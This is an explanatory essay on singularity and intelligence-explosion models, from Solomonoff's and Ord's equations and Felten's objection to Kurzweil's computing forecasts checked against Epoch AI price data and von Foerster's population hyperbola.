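When the machines' contribution equals that of the human researchers, *c* is 2 and the cost halves every two years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *k*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because of the *c*² term, the size of the community reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending.

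If *R* is 1, one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and infinity is about 4½ years away. If *R* is 0.1, the wait is about 11 years, and if *R* is 0.01, it is about 21½ years. Spending a hundred times less delays infinity by only 17 years, because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computing.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. By 2025, after forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. If people then spent $10 million a year, *R* would be 0.1, and the curve would go to infinity around 2036.

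He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He worried most about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. This had required new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" in those that nobody had yet discovered.

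Both Solomonoff's equations and Moravec's treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In August 2026, Ord showed how much their results depend on this assumption. AI companies design a system, train it and only then use it to work on its successor, so the gains come in rounds. If d*A*/d*t* = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, continuous improvement makes *A* infinite at *t* = 1. If each round instead takes one unit of time and the improvement arrives at the end, *A* is only 2 at *t* = 1, and the next four rounds bring it to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This is still faster than any exponential, but *A* never becomes infinite, because it is finite after every round and only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period.

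Ord proved that a process of this kind has a singularity if and only if the generation times of successive rounds have a finite sum and capability eventually passes every limit, even if it does so slowly.

The two sums from the doubling times also apply to the first condition. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, there is no singularity, however much each round achieves. If it takes 1/2^*n* years, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and there is a singularity even if each round adds only the same fixed amount. Ord credits Moravec with a similar finding about computer speeds. There is a singularity if the machines of the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if they are only *n* times as fast.

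As with the exponent of 1.01, a singularity in this sense need not be dramatic. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds 1/*n* to capability. This example meets both conditions, and capability becomes infinite after about 100 units of time. But halfway through that time, after some 10³⁰ rounds, capability has risen by only about 69.

The theorem is a better argument against a literal infinity than Kurzweil's remark about finite matter, because it shows that the time between generations would have to shrink toward zero. In Solomonoff's sequence as Ord tells it, the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes. Nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in two minutes. In the essay on the anniversary page, Kurzweil put the generations of chips about two years apart. As long as there is some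 minimum time between generations, growth cannot reach an asymptote, however much each generation improves on the last.

Ord expects a minimum for every kind of improvement. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, a better method of training takes months, and rewriting the software around an existing model can take seconds. The quickest loops probably run out of gains soon if nothing else improves. He considers the following course plausible:

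1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This sequence contains no singularity, but Ord does not find that reassuring. Even if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

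### Felten's objection

The models so far assume that more capable machines are much better at improving their successors. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, questioned this in a series of blog posts in January 2018. In the first, Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting growth to become infinite, and that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Solomonoff's and Moravec's models do provide a theoretical basis, if one accepts their assumptions. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that population and economic output had grown faster than exponentially over long periods. He thought most people would call it a singularity if growth became far faster than it is now, even if it never became infinite.

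Felten makes his more important argument in the second post, also published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Since the 1980s, computing power has grown exponentially and chess algorithms have improved at a similar pace. But the Elo ratings of chess programs, which measure their strength, have risen in almost a straight line. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the points against them. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in intelligence would bring only linear gains in the ability to design better machines.

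In that case, intelligence, *I*, would grow at a rate proportional to ln *I*. Felten's equation lacks the factor of *W* that multiplies the logarithm in Kurzweil's *W* ln *W*, so it gives much slower growth. Intelligence at time *T* would be roughly proportional to *T* ln *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Between *T* = 10 and *T* = 100 it would grow about twentyfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth.

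Felten found it very plausible that machine design is like this, though he did not claim to know it. He based this view on his study of computational complexity, the theory of how much computation different problems require, and concluded that believers in the singularity have the burden of proof. The philosopher David Thorstad likewise argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. This is a fair criticism of Good's "unquestionably" and Kurzweil's logarithm, neither of which comes with evidence about how much a better designer helps.

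The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Ord points out that they come from a more basic measure of strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten, so a rating that rises in a straight line means that strength grows exponentially. It is not clear which scale is the natural one for chess, let alone for intelligence.

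In Felten's equation too, if *I* is a scale like Elo, the strength it measures grows as the exponential of *T* ln *T*, which is faster than any ordinary exponential. The same machines could then be described as improving barely faster than linearly, going by *I*, or explosively, going by strength. But switching from a logarithmic scale to the underlying quantity cannot produce a singularity, because the exponential of a finite number is finite. Felten's case against a literal infinity is therefore stronger than his case against an explosion.

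The length of a round is easier to agree on because everyone can measure it in months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long they take to go from one generation of models to the next.

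## Are the singularity and Kurzweil's take-off the same event?

In Kurzweil's account, the take-off and the singularity are two parts of the same curve. He connects them on page 10 of *The Singularity Is Near*, when discussing Ulam's report of his conversation with von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity". Kurzweil finds two observations in it, acceleration and singularity. He explains acceleration as exponential progress and singularity as the explosive growth that follows the knee.

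Neither explanation quite matches Ulam's sentence. Progress can accelerate without being exponential. A falling stone accelerates, for example, but the distance it has fallen grows only with the square of the time. Ulam also wrote of a singularity after which human affairs as we know them could not continue, whereas an exponential curve continues past its knee exactly as before. On Kurzweil's reading, the second observation follows from the first.

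The epigraph Kurzweil chose for this part of the book is closer to Ulam's view. In it, the futurist Michael Anissimov expects "a fundamental discontinuity" once the first superhuman intelligence starts to improve itself. But Kurzweil himself expects the curve to continue unbroken, and only people who have not enhanced themselves to experience a break.

In 2005 Kurzweil thought the trends were only beginning to reach the knee, so the knee is the onset and the singularity is a much steeper stretch decades later. How much steeper depends on the trend. If computing power doubles every year, it grows about a trillionfold between 2005 and 2045. His other trend, the rate of technical change, doubles only once a decade, so it would be 16 times as high in 2045 as in 2005. A year's worth of progress at the 2005 rate would then take about three weeks. People would struggle to keep up with that, but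 it is much slower than what he calls the appearance of "infinite speed".

He calls the singularity itself a "future period", and in his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that it is "not a discrete event".

### Vinge, Broderick and Kurzweil compared

| | Vinge | Broderick | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mind more intelligent than any human | Accelerating technology, which may include such a mind | Exponential growth of information technology |
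| Continuity | A break with the past, whether it comes abruptly or gradually | A curve that seems to go straight up | A smooth curve that looks like a break to unenhanced people |
| The far side | Harder to understand than any past advance, perhaps unknowable | Mostly hidden, though he describes parts of it | Difficult to describe, but not impossible |
| Who crosses over | Machines, networks or people with amplified minds | People and machines, perhaps merged | Humanity, merged with its machines |
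| Date | When the first such mind exists, between 2005 and 2030 | When the curve shoots up, between 2030 and 2100 | When computing reaches a chosen level, in 2045 |

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about which comes first, the new minds or the steep progress. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge called very steep progress "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". He agreed with Bostrom that even nanotechnology would not cause a singularity without superintelligence, because the designs would become too complex for people and progress would level off. For Kurzweil, steep progress comes first and produces the new minds along the way.

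Vinge's and Kurzweil's definitions put the singularity at different dates. Kurzweil expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He pointed out that such computers would also remember billions of facts precisely and share their knowledge very quickly. They would therefore surpass people in some respects from the start, and probably in most respects soon afterwards. By Vinge's definition, that would be the singularity. If Kurzweil's timetable is right, Vinge's singularity comes around 2030 and Kurzweil's about fifteen years later.

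Vinge and Kurzweil also differ on whether human identity would survive the change. Kurzweil expects machine intelligence inside our brains to at least double in power every year while the biological part stays the same, so that the machine part eventually dominates. He still counts the result as human, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". In 1998, Vinge had doubted that identity would survive a change as large as an embryo's growth into a child. Kurzweil's transition is smooth partly because he calls the machines human. Someone who counts them as a different species could accept every point on his curve and still call the transition the replacement of humanity.

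### What happens in 2045?

Kurzweil works out the date in chapter 3 of the book. He expects a $1,000 computer to match all human brains combined by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computers, it would buy a billion of these machines each year, with a billion times the combined power of all human brains in 2005. He considers this change profound enough to count as the singularity.

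Kurzweil could have chosen an earlier milestone. By his figures, each year's new computers would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he decided that this would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. The date depends heavily on his choice of a billion times human capacity. If computing power doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes ten years, so requiring only a million times human capacity would move the date to about 2035, and requiring a trillion times would move it to about 2055.

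On Kurzweil's curve, computing power keeps doubling after 2045 as it did before. He gets that date by choosing a threshold, whereas the asymptote of a hyperbola follows from the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's date also differs from Vinge's, because we could know that computing power had reached the billionfold level without knowing whether any machine was more intelligent than a person.

The book also contains a graph called "Countdown to Singularity", on which the gaps between major events shrink steadily from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The graph's title suggests extending the line to the day when the gap is zero. Kelly cited an extension by the blogger Kevin Drum, which Kurzweil called "utterly invalid". Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one counts the years before the present, so it can never reach the present or any later date.

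### The event horizon and the debate of 1998

Kurzweil told Kelly that "singularity" is a metaphor for the event horizon of a black hole and does not refer to infinity. He argued that although it is difficult to see past the horizon, we can work out what the inside of a black hole is like, and that we can reason about life after the singularity in the same way. He also mentioned that some information may leak out of black holes through the faint radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted.

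Kurzweil's explanation of the horizon by the high density there is slightly wrong, because a black hole with the mass of a billion suns has, on average, about one-fiftieth the density of water. The metaphor suits him better in that a traveller crossing the horizon notices nothing, while anyone watching from outside loses sight of the traveller for good. Kurzweil expects the same difference between people who merge with machines and people who don't.

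Vinge described a more forbidding horizon, which his 1993 paper called "an opaque wall across the future". Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list followed. The most common objection was to Vinge's claim that nobody could understand what came after the singularity. He was used to people doubting instead that machines could match human minds.

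Hanson attacked the comparison with goldfish. He thought goldfish cannot understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans have a general language and sciences of the mind, so somebody could explain a more capable mind to us even if we couldn't have invented it. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, compared the two minds to computers with different amounts of memory, which can run the same programs in principle, whereas a wristwatch cannot. This is a good argument about what is possible in principle, but an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read would be useless in practice. Sullivan also accepted that some ideas might be too big for us to hold in mind.

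Others argued that we could predict a good deal without understanding much. In the collection by Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies know nothing of human society but sensibly avoid large animals, including us. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics, so we can already rule out signals faster than light. Bostrom thought that the new minds would have the values their makers gave them, provided that nobody made a serious mistake, and would shape the world to suit those values. If so, we might predict the result from what the makers wanted. But this argument depends heavily on nobody making a serious mistake, and a mistake about values is one of the main things people fear.

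Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, took Vinge's side. He argued that our expectations about the future rest on evolution, scarcity and human nature, none of which would necessarily survive a superintelligence. Yet he was confident that the singularity would be good, which is hard to reconcile with being unable to see past it. Broderick made some guesses about what would follow the singularity. He quoted a warning by the researcher Anders Sandberg that declaring the future unpredictable ends further inquiry, much as calling something the will of God does.

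In his replies, Vinge distinguished the mild claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past from the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He still thought the mild claim very credible. His intuition favoured the strong claim, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to find a more familiar kind of superhuman plausible. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but its unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

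Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but nine days later he complained that Vinge's singularity seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This understates the mild claim, which is also about our ability to follow those changes. But the mild claim does make the wall a matter of degree. On this point Vinge is close to Kurzweil, who also thinks that what lies beyond the singularity is difficult but not impossible to describe.

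### Would self-improving machines end the old curve?

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about whether the old trends would continue once machines took over the research. In Moravec's equations, computing power grows exponentially while people do the research and goes to infinity soon after computers overtake them, so we can use the old trend to predict when machines will take over, but not how computing power will grow afterwards. Kurzweil thinks the trend remains useful even then. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he considers the objection that change must stop accelerating once it is too fast for humans to follow, and replies that machine intelligence "will enable the trend to continue".

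That answers the objection, but it does not explain why the trend should continue at the same pace. If slow human thinking is what limits progress, replacing it with something a million times faster should push progress ahead of the old curve. The curve would keep its shape only if further improvements became harder to find at a rate that offset the faster thinking.

One of Kurzweil's own examples makes the problem worse. He writes that scientists who were a million times more intelligent than today's, and worked a million times faster, would make a century of progress in an hour, which is about 877,000 times the present rate. If the rate doubled once a decade, it would take almost 200 years to reach that level. Kurzweil says only that the rate is doubling every decade "right now", so it could double faster later. But in that case Moravec is right that we can't use the old curve to predict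 what happens.

The mailing list had already discussed much of this. Yudkowsky had written that computing speed doubles every two years, and that computers would reach human level around 2035. If those computers then did the research, each doubling would take half as long as the last (as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model), and computing power would soon be infinite. Hanson asked what the doubling time depended on. If it depended on the number of minds in the world, it should have fallen sharply since 1930, because the population had tripled. If it depended on the number of people working on computer hardware, doubling that number should halve the doubling time, and he thought nobody expected this.

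Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sequence as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast, and that nothing justified continuing it forever. He still held that the human progress curve would no longer apply once AI could influence the speed of progress. Sullivan disagreed, arguing that engineers were already using chips to design better chips, so the feedback loop was partly closed, and progress was still merely exponential. Handing the rest of the work to machines was the obvious next step, but he saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

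Whether the singularity and Kurzweil's take-off are the same event depends on how much of each round of improvement consists of thinking. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months: engineers spend six designing the chips, and builders spend 18 on the factory. Machines that finished the design instantly would shorten the wait by only a quarter. If they could also build the factory in a week, the old doubling time would be of very little use for predicting the new pace. Sullivan's observation shows that a partly closed loop can produce exponential growth, but it is weak evidence about a loop with no slow human steps.

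### Three ways of sorting the ideas

During the discussion, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". A mathematician sees a place where models break down, for example, while an economist sees one more revolution like the earlier ones. In 2007 he sorted the ideas more seriously, in an essay called *Three Major Singularity Schools*:

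| School | Basic claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | The curves are smooth enough to date new technologies in advance |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will produce minds more intelligent than ours | Nobody can predict what happens after that |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other, as in a nuclear chain reaction |

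He argued that the basic claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, for instance, claims to see past the horizon and assumes that an intelligence explosion would leave the curve unchanged. Kurzweil does something similar when he writes that machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours by the end of the century. The other two strong claims also conflict, because if we can predict nothing about a superhuman mind, we cannot predict that it will build a better one.

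In 2010 Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term:

| Meaning | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology that speeds up the development of more |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems that keep improving themselves |
| Superintelligence | The arrival of minds more intelligent than ours |
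| Prediction horizon | A point beyond which we cannot foresee the future |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organization |
| Complexity disaster | A crisis in a system that has become too interconnected |
| Inflexion point | The moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Sandberg thinks few people, if any, consider the last one plausible. He reduces the list to three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Bostrom, he says, noticed them first. Sandberg lists Vinge under the prediction horizon, although he acknowledges that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings. Vinge would fit better under superintelligence, given his own definition.

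The inflexion point is the oddest meaning of "singularity" listed, because it would make the singularity the end of acceleration. Someone who used the word this way could accept all of Kurzweil's data up to that point but expect growth to slow afterwards, whereas he predicts that it will keep accelerating.

The same year, the philosopher David Chalmers made a simpler distinction in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, between an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and a speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones. Either could happen without the other, though he thought they would go well together. He took the core meaning of "singularity" to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything became infinite. By that standard, Vinge's singularity is a central case, but a steep curve alone doesn't qualify. Kurzweil's would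 qualify, whatever level computing reaches in 2045, because he expects machines to redesign themselves.

### Two test cases

The singularity and Kurzweil's take-off are different events if one can happen without the other. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described a future in which hardware takes off but no superhuman mind appears, because the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". If hardware power doubled every year for forty years, it would grow about a trillionfold, but software would improve by only forty equal steps. Software would improve no more in the last ten years, when the hardware curve would look vertical, than in the first ten.

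Vinge did not claim the principle was true, and he admitted he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. But he suggested watching how programmers build large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept trying to specify everything a system does, but would expect a singularity if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, are one such method.

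In this future, the trend in computing passes its knee and in 2045 reaches the level Kurzweil predicted for that year. But there is no singularity in Vinge's sense, and probably none that Kurzweil would recognize, because people would have nothing more intelligent to merge with. He based his date on hardware and assumed the software would be ready. In 2005 he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

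In the opposite case, slow, steady progress feels like a sudden leap. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence grows in a straight line. Suppose it gains one point a year, and every human scores between 100 and 105. People are not very sensitive to differences far below their own level, so machines seem equally stupid for a century. They then pass the least intelligent person and, five years later, the most intelligent one.

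Here linear growth becomes noticeable just as Kurzweil's exponential does at its knee, so people could believe they had reached the knee even though growth was not exponential. If the machines were now good enough to design better ones, Good's loop could begin, and Vinge's singularity would then happen without the accelerating growth that is supposed to lead up to it.

Yudkowsky held an extreme version of this view in 1998. He thought existing computers were enough for a well-funded project to build a superhuman AI, even if nothing outside his own field improved, so his argument did not depend on Moore's law continuing. "We passed the point of no return in 1996", he wrote. He had T-shirts that said "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction, and nobody met it.

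## What shape has technological growth followed so far?

Over the twentieth century as a whole, computing grew faster than any single exponential. Since about 2000 it has grown more slowly than the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to it. World population followed a hyperbola until the 1970s and has since grown more slowly than that curve.

### Kurzweil's 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence for double exponential growth is his plot of 49 machines. The earliest are the tabulators of the 1890 US census, and the latest include personal computers. For each machine, he calculated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second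 for $1,000, and that the industry was by then adding that much every day.

Using machines he described as "famous" weakens the design, because people tend to remember machines that were unusually good for their time. But this bias would raise the whole line without changing its shape, unless what made a machine famous changed over the decades.

He then extended the curve and expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, enough to match a human brain. He based that figure on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second per connection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he halved the requirement to 10¹⁶ and kept the date. His fitted formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023.

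Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated how much computing buyers of AI chips got for their money. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. A bit-operation count multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for working with shorter, less precise numbers. Dividing by eight gives the number of operations on 8-bit numbers, which are already very short. By this measure, $1,000 bought 7 × 10¹³ operations per second in early 2023, about 140 times less than Kurzweil had forecast. At the end of 2025 it bought 1.8 × 10¹⁴, still 57 times less than that forecast. Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the data, falls short by a factor of 22. If Kurzweil meant dollars of about the year 2000, adjusting for inflation roughly halves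 these gaps.

The comparison depends on what counts as a calculation, but a different choice would not make Kurzweil's forecast accurate. From 2000 onwards, his curve counts only the simple calculations a neural network makes at each connection. He thought these were at least 100 times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations, which gave his forecast a large advantage over his twentieth-century data. AI chips specialize in this kind of arithmetic, so Epoch's figures are a fair comparison. His forecast would look worse against the series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), which counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Both sources use the chips' theoretical peak speed and leave out the cost of electricity, and Epoch's prices also leave out the rest of the computer.

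Epoch found that between 2023 and 2025 the performance a dollar buys doubled every 1.7 years. At that pace $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second in about 2035, twelve years later than Kurzweil predicted. Epoch's range of uncertainty, from 1.4 to 2.3 years per doubling, puts the date between 2034 and 2039. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected one to match his estimate of the brain's processing speed by 2010, and the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 passed 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2013.

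Kurzweil's missed price forecast is a problem for his curve as well as his date. The fitted formula gives a doubling time of 11 months for 2023. An earlier study by Epoch AI of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or every 2.1 years for GPUs used for machine learning. Epoch studied different kinds of machine than Kurzweil did, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But both of its doubling times are longer than the one year he reported in 2001, and his theory requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

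Some other figures look closer to his. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years on 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years on 32-bit numbers since the mid-2000s. However, the chips' prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. They also criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, that progress has been much faster. It is based on comparing older chips working on 16-bit numbers with newer ones working on 4-bit numbers, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was.

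### Steady acceleration or a break in the 1940s?

Even for the twentieth century, an upward bend on a logarithmic plot need not mean that progress accelerated steadily. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, five times as many as Kurzweil, and measured them all against a person calculating by hand. He found a sharp break around the Second World War:

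| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation to the 1940s | about 3% | about 23 years |
| 1945 to 1980 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| After 1980 | 64% | 1.1 years |

(The growth rates are logarithmic, so 69 per cent would be one doubling a year.)

The best-fitting year for the break was 1944, though nearby years fitted almost as well. Mechanical calculators had made little difference before then. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

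On these figures, Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 averages a long period of slow progress with a few years of very fast progress. Nordhaus considers the pre-1945 data weak, and some estimates for the same machine differ by a factor of three. But doubling every three years would have multiplied performance by about 1,000 between 1910 and 1940, a gain too large for errors of that size to hide.

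The tasks in Nordhaus's index change over time, from adding up columns of figures to running modern test software, so the index could have drifted. To check this, he had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the index, which is close agreement over such a large range.

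Progress since 1945 has not accelerated steadily either. Growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and sped up again around 1985.

### Six series and four curves

The most careful statistical test is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses six data series: how much data a device can store, how fast a cable can carry it, how fast a machine can calculate, and the same three measures per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that beat all earlier ones.

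They fitted a family of curves in which a single number, λ, sets the shape:

*y* = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when *y* becomes infinite. With λ = −1 the curve is the simple hyperbola. With λ = −0.1 the doubling time falls by about seven years per century, so it might be eight years in 1900 and one year in 2000.

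λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential. They could not say when any of the curves would reach infinity, because the margins of error on the dates were too wide.

They then compared this family with two alternatives, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They scored each curve on fit, with a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five series out of six, and the hyperbolic curve scored better than the double exponential in four, but the scores were too close to rank the three. The curves nearly coincide over the range of the data and diverge widely afterwards.

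Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales wrote in a shorter piece, *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), that the hyperbola fits better than Kurzweil's curve "more often than not". That is true of four series out of six, but it suggests more confidence than the full paper supports. More interestingly, they argued that because nobody should expect technology to reach infinity, a hyperbolic trend is a sign that some fundamental change must come before the date of the asymptote. They thought Kurzweil had dismissed such curves too quickly by taking the infinity literally.

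Three of the six series measure the same technologies as the other three and only add the price, so the six are not independent tests. The success of the joined exponentials also leaves open Nordhaus's explanation, a single break followed by ordinary exponential growth. Nagy and his colleagues distrust that curve for forecasting, because anyone who allows one break cannot know when the next will come. They trust their own curves only a little more, since all of them describe data they already had. The database dates from 2006, before the slower doublings in the price of GPU computing.

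### The "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart covers a far longer period, from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each point represents a major event. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the event happened, and its height shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

In his essay for The Technium, Kelly took the straight line as a sign of exponential growth. An exponential is straight only when one axis is logarithmic and the other is linear. With two logarithmic axes, a line that falls at 45 degrees means that each gap between milestones is a fixed share of the time remaining until the present. Suppose that milestones occurred 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each nine-tenths of the time remaining. If the pattern continued,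 the next milestones would have come one year ago and five weeks ago, and infinitely many more would have followed before today. This is hyperbolic growth, with its asymptote at the date the chart is drawn.

Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When Kevin Drum extended the line, it pointed to a singularity happening now. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due then.

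Kelly's point holds only if Franklin makes his own list of milestones. Of the four in the example, he would have known only the first two, and the later one dates from 1026, 774 years before 1800. No line through those two points leads to 1800. To get one, he would have had to add events from around 1700 and 1790 that we would leave out. He probably would have added some, because recent events seem more important to the people who lived through them. If every generation does this, the line always points to the present, and it reflects how people remember history.

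Kurzweil replied that Drum's extension was invalid "for just the reasons you cite", and that he had meant the chart only to show that evolution and technology had sped up. He wrote that extending such a trend requires plotting time on a linear axis and the length of the gaps on a logarithmic one. On that kind of plot, the milestones in the example form a line that bends down ever more steeply, because the gap shrinks tenfold over 9,000 years and then tenfold again over 900. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims, the line would be straight. Taken at face value, his chart therefore shows a different kind of acceleration from the one in his theory.

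The result is doubtful because it depends on which events count and on treating them as equally important. It is hard to say what would make the personal computer as large a step as the first cells. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted curves to a list of milestones in 2002 and became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the problems of long-term technology prediction, cites his *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

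In 2021 Modis proposed a test. If milestones had kept to the exponential schedule, the previous twenty years should have produced about five as important as the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure. He found none. Someone else might count gene editing or the neural networks behind today's AI, but would still struggle to reach five. The test relies on the same kind of personal judgement as the chart, but its result could have contradicted Modis.

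### Friday, 13 November 2026

World population is the best example of a hyperbola that fitted the past well and then failed. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gave an exact date on which it would become infinite. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted an equation to 24 published population estimates, the latest for 1958. In this equation, the number of people added each year grows roughly with the square of the population, so doubling the population makes the annual increase about four times as large.

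*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the resulting formula, in which *N* is the population in year *t*:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost the simple hyperbola. The number 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

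Here is what the formula gives for the start of several years, next to the actual population:

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula | Actual annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | just under 2% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
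| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

The table shows why accounts disagree about when the curve failed. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still larger than the formula predicted. Others date the departure to the 1960s or 1970s. The population grew faster than the formula in the 1960s and built up a lead. Its growth rate then began to fall while the formula's kept rising, and the two were equal in about 1975. The curve took another twenty years to catch up with the population, so the formula would still have seemed to be doing well to anyone who watched only the total.

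Von Foerster told TIME that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The magazine added that he did not really believe the population would become infinite. His calculation assumed that technology would always supply enough food, so he was describing what would happen if nothing limited growth.

For most of history, more people meant more workers and more ideas, which produced more food, which kept more children alive. This loop makes growth faster than exponential. It broke in the second half of the twentieth century, when people became richer and had fewer children, so extra production no longer led to extra people. Nagy and colleagues also attribute the break mostly to falling fertility. Famine and crowding were not the main causes, and the 24 data points showed no sign of the coming break.

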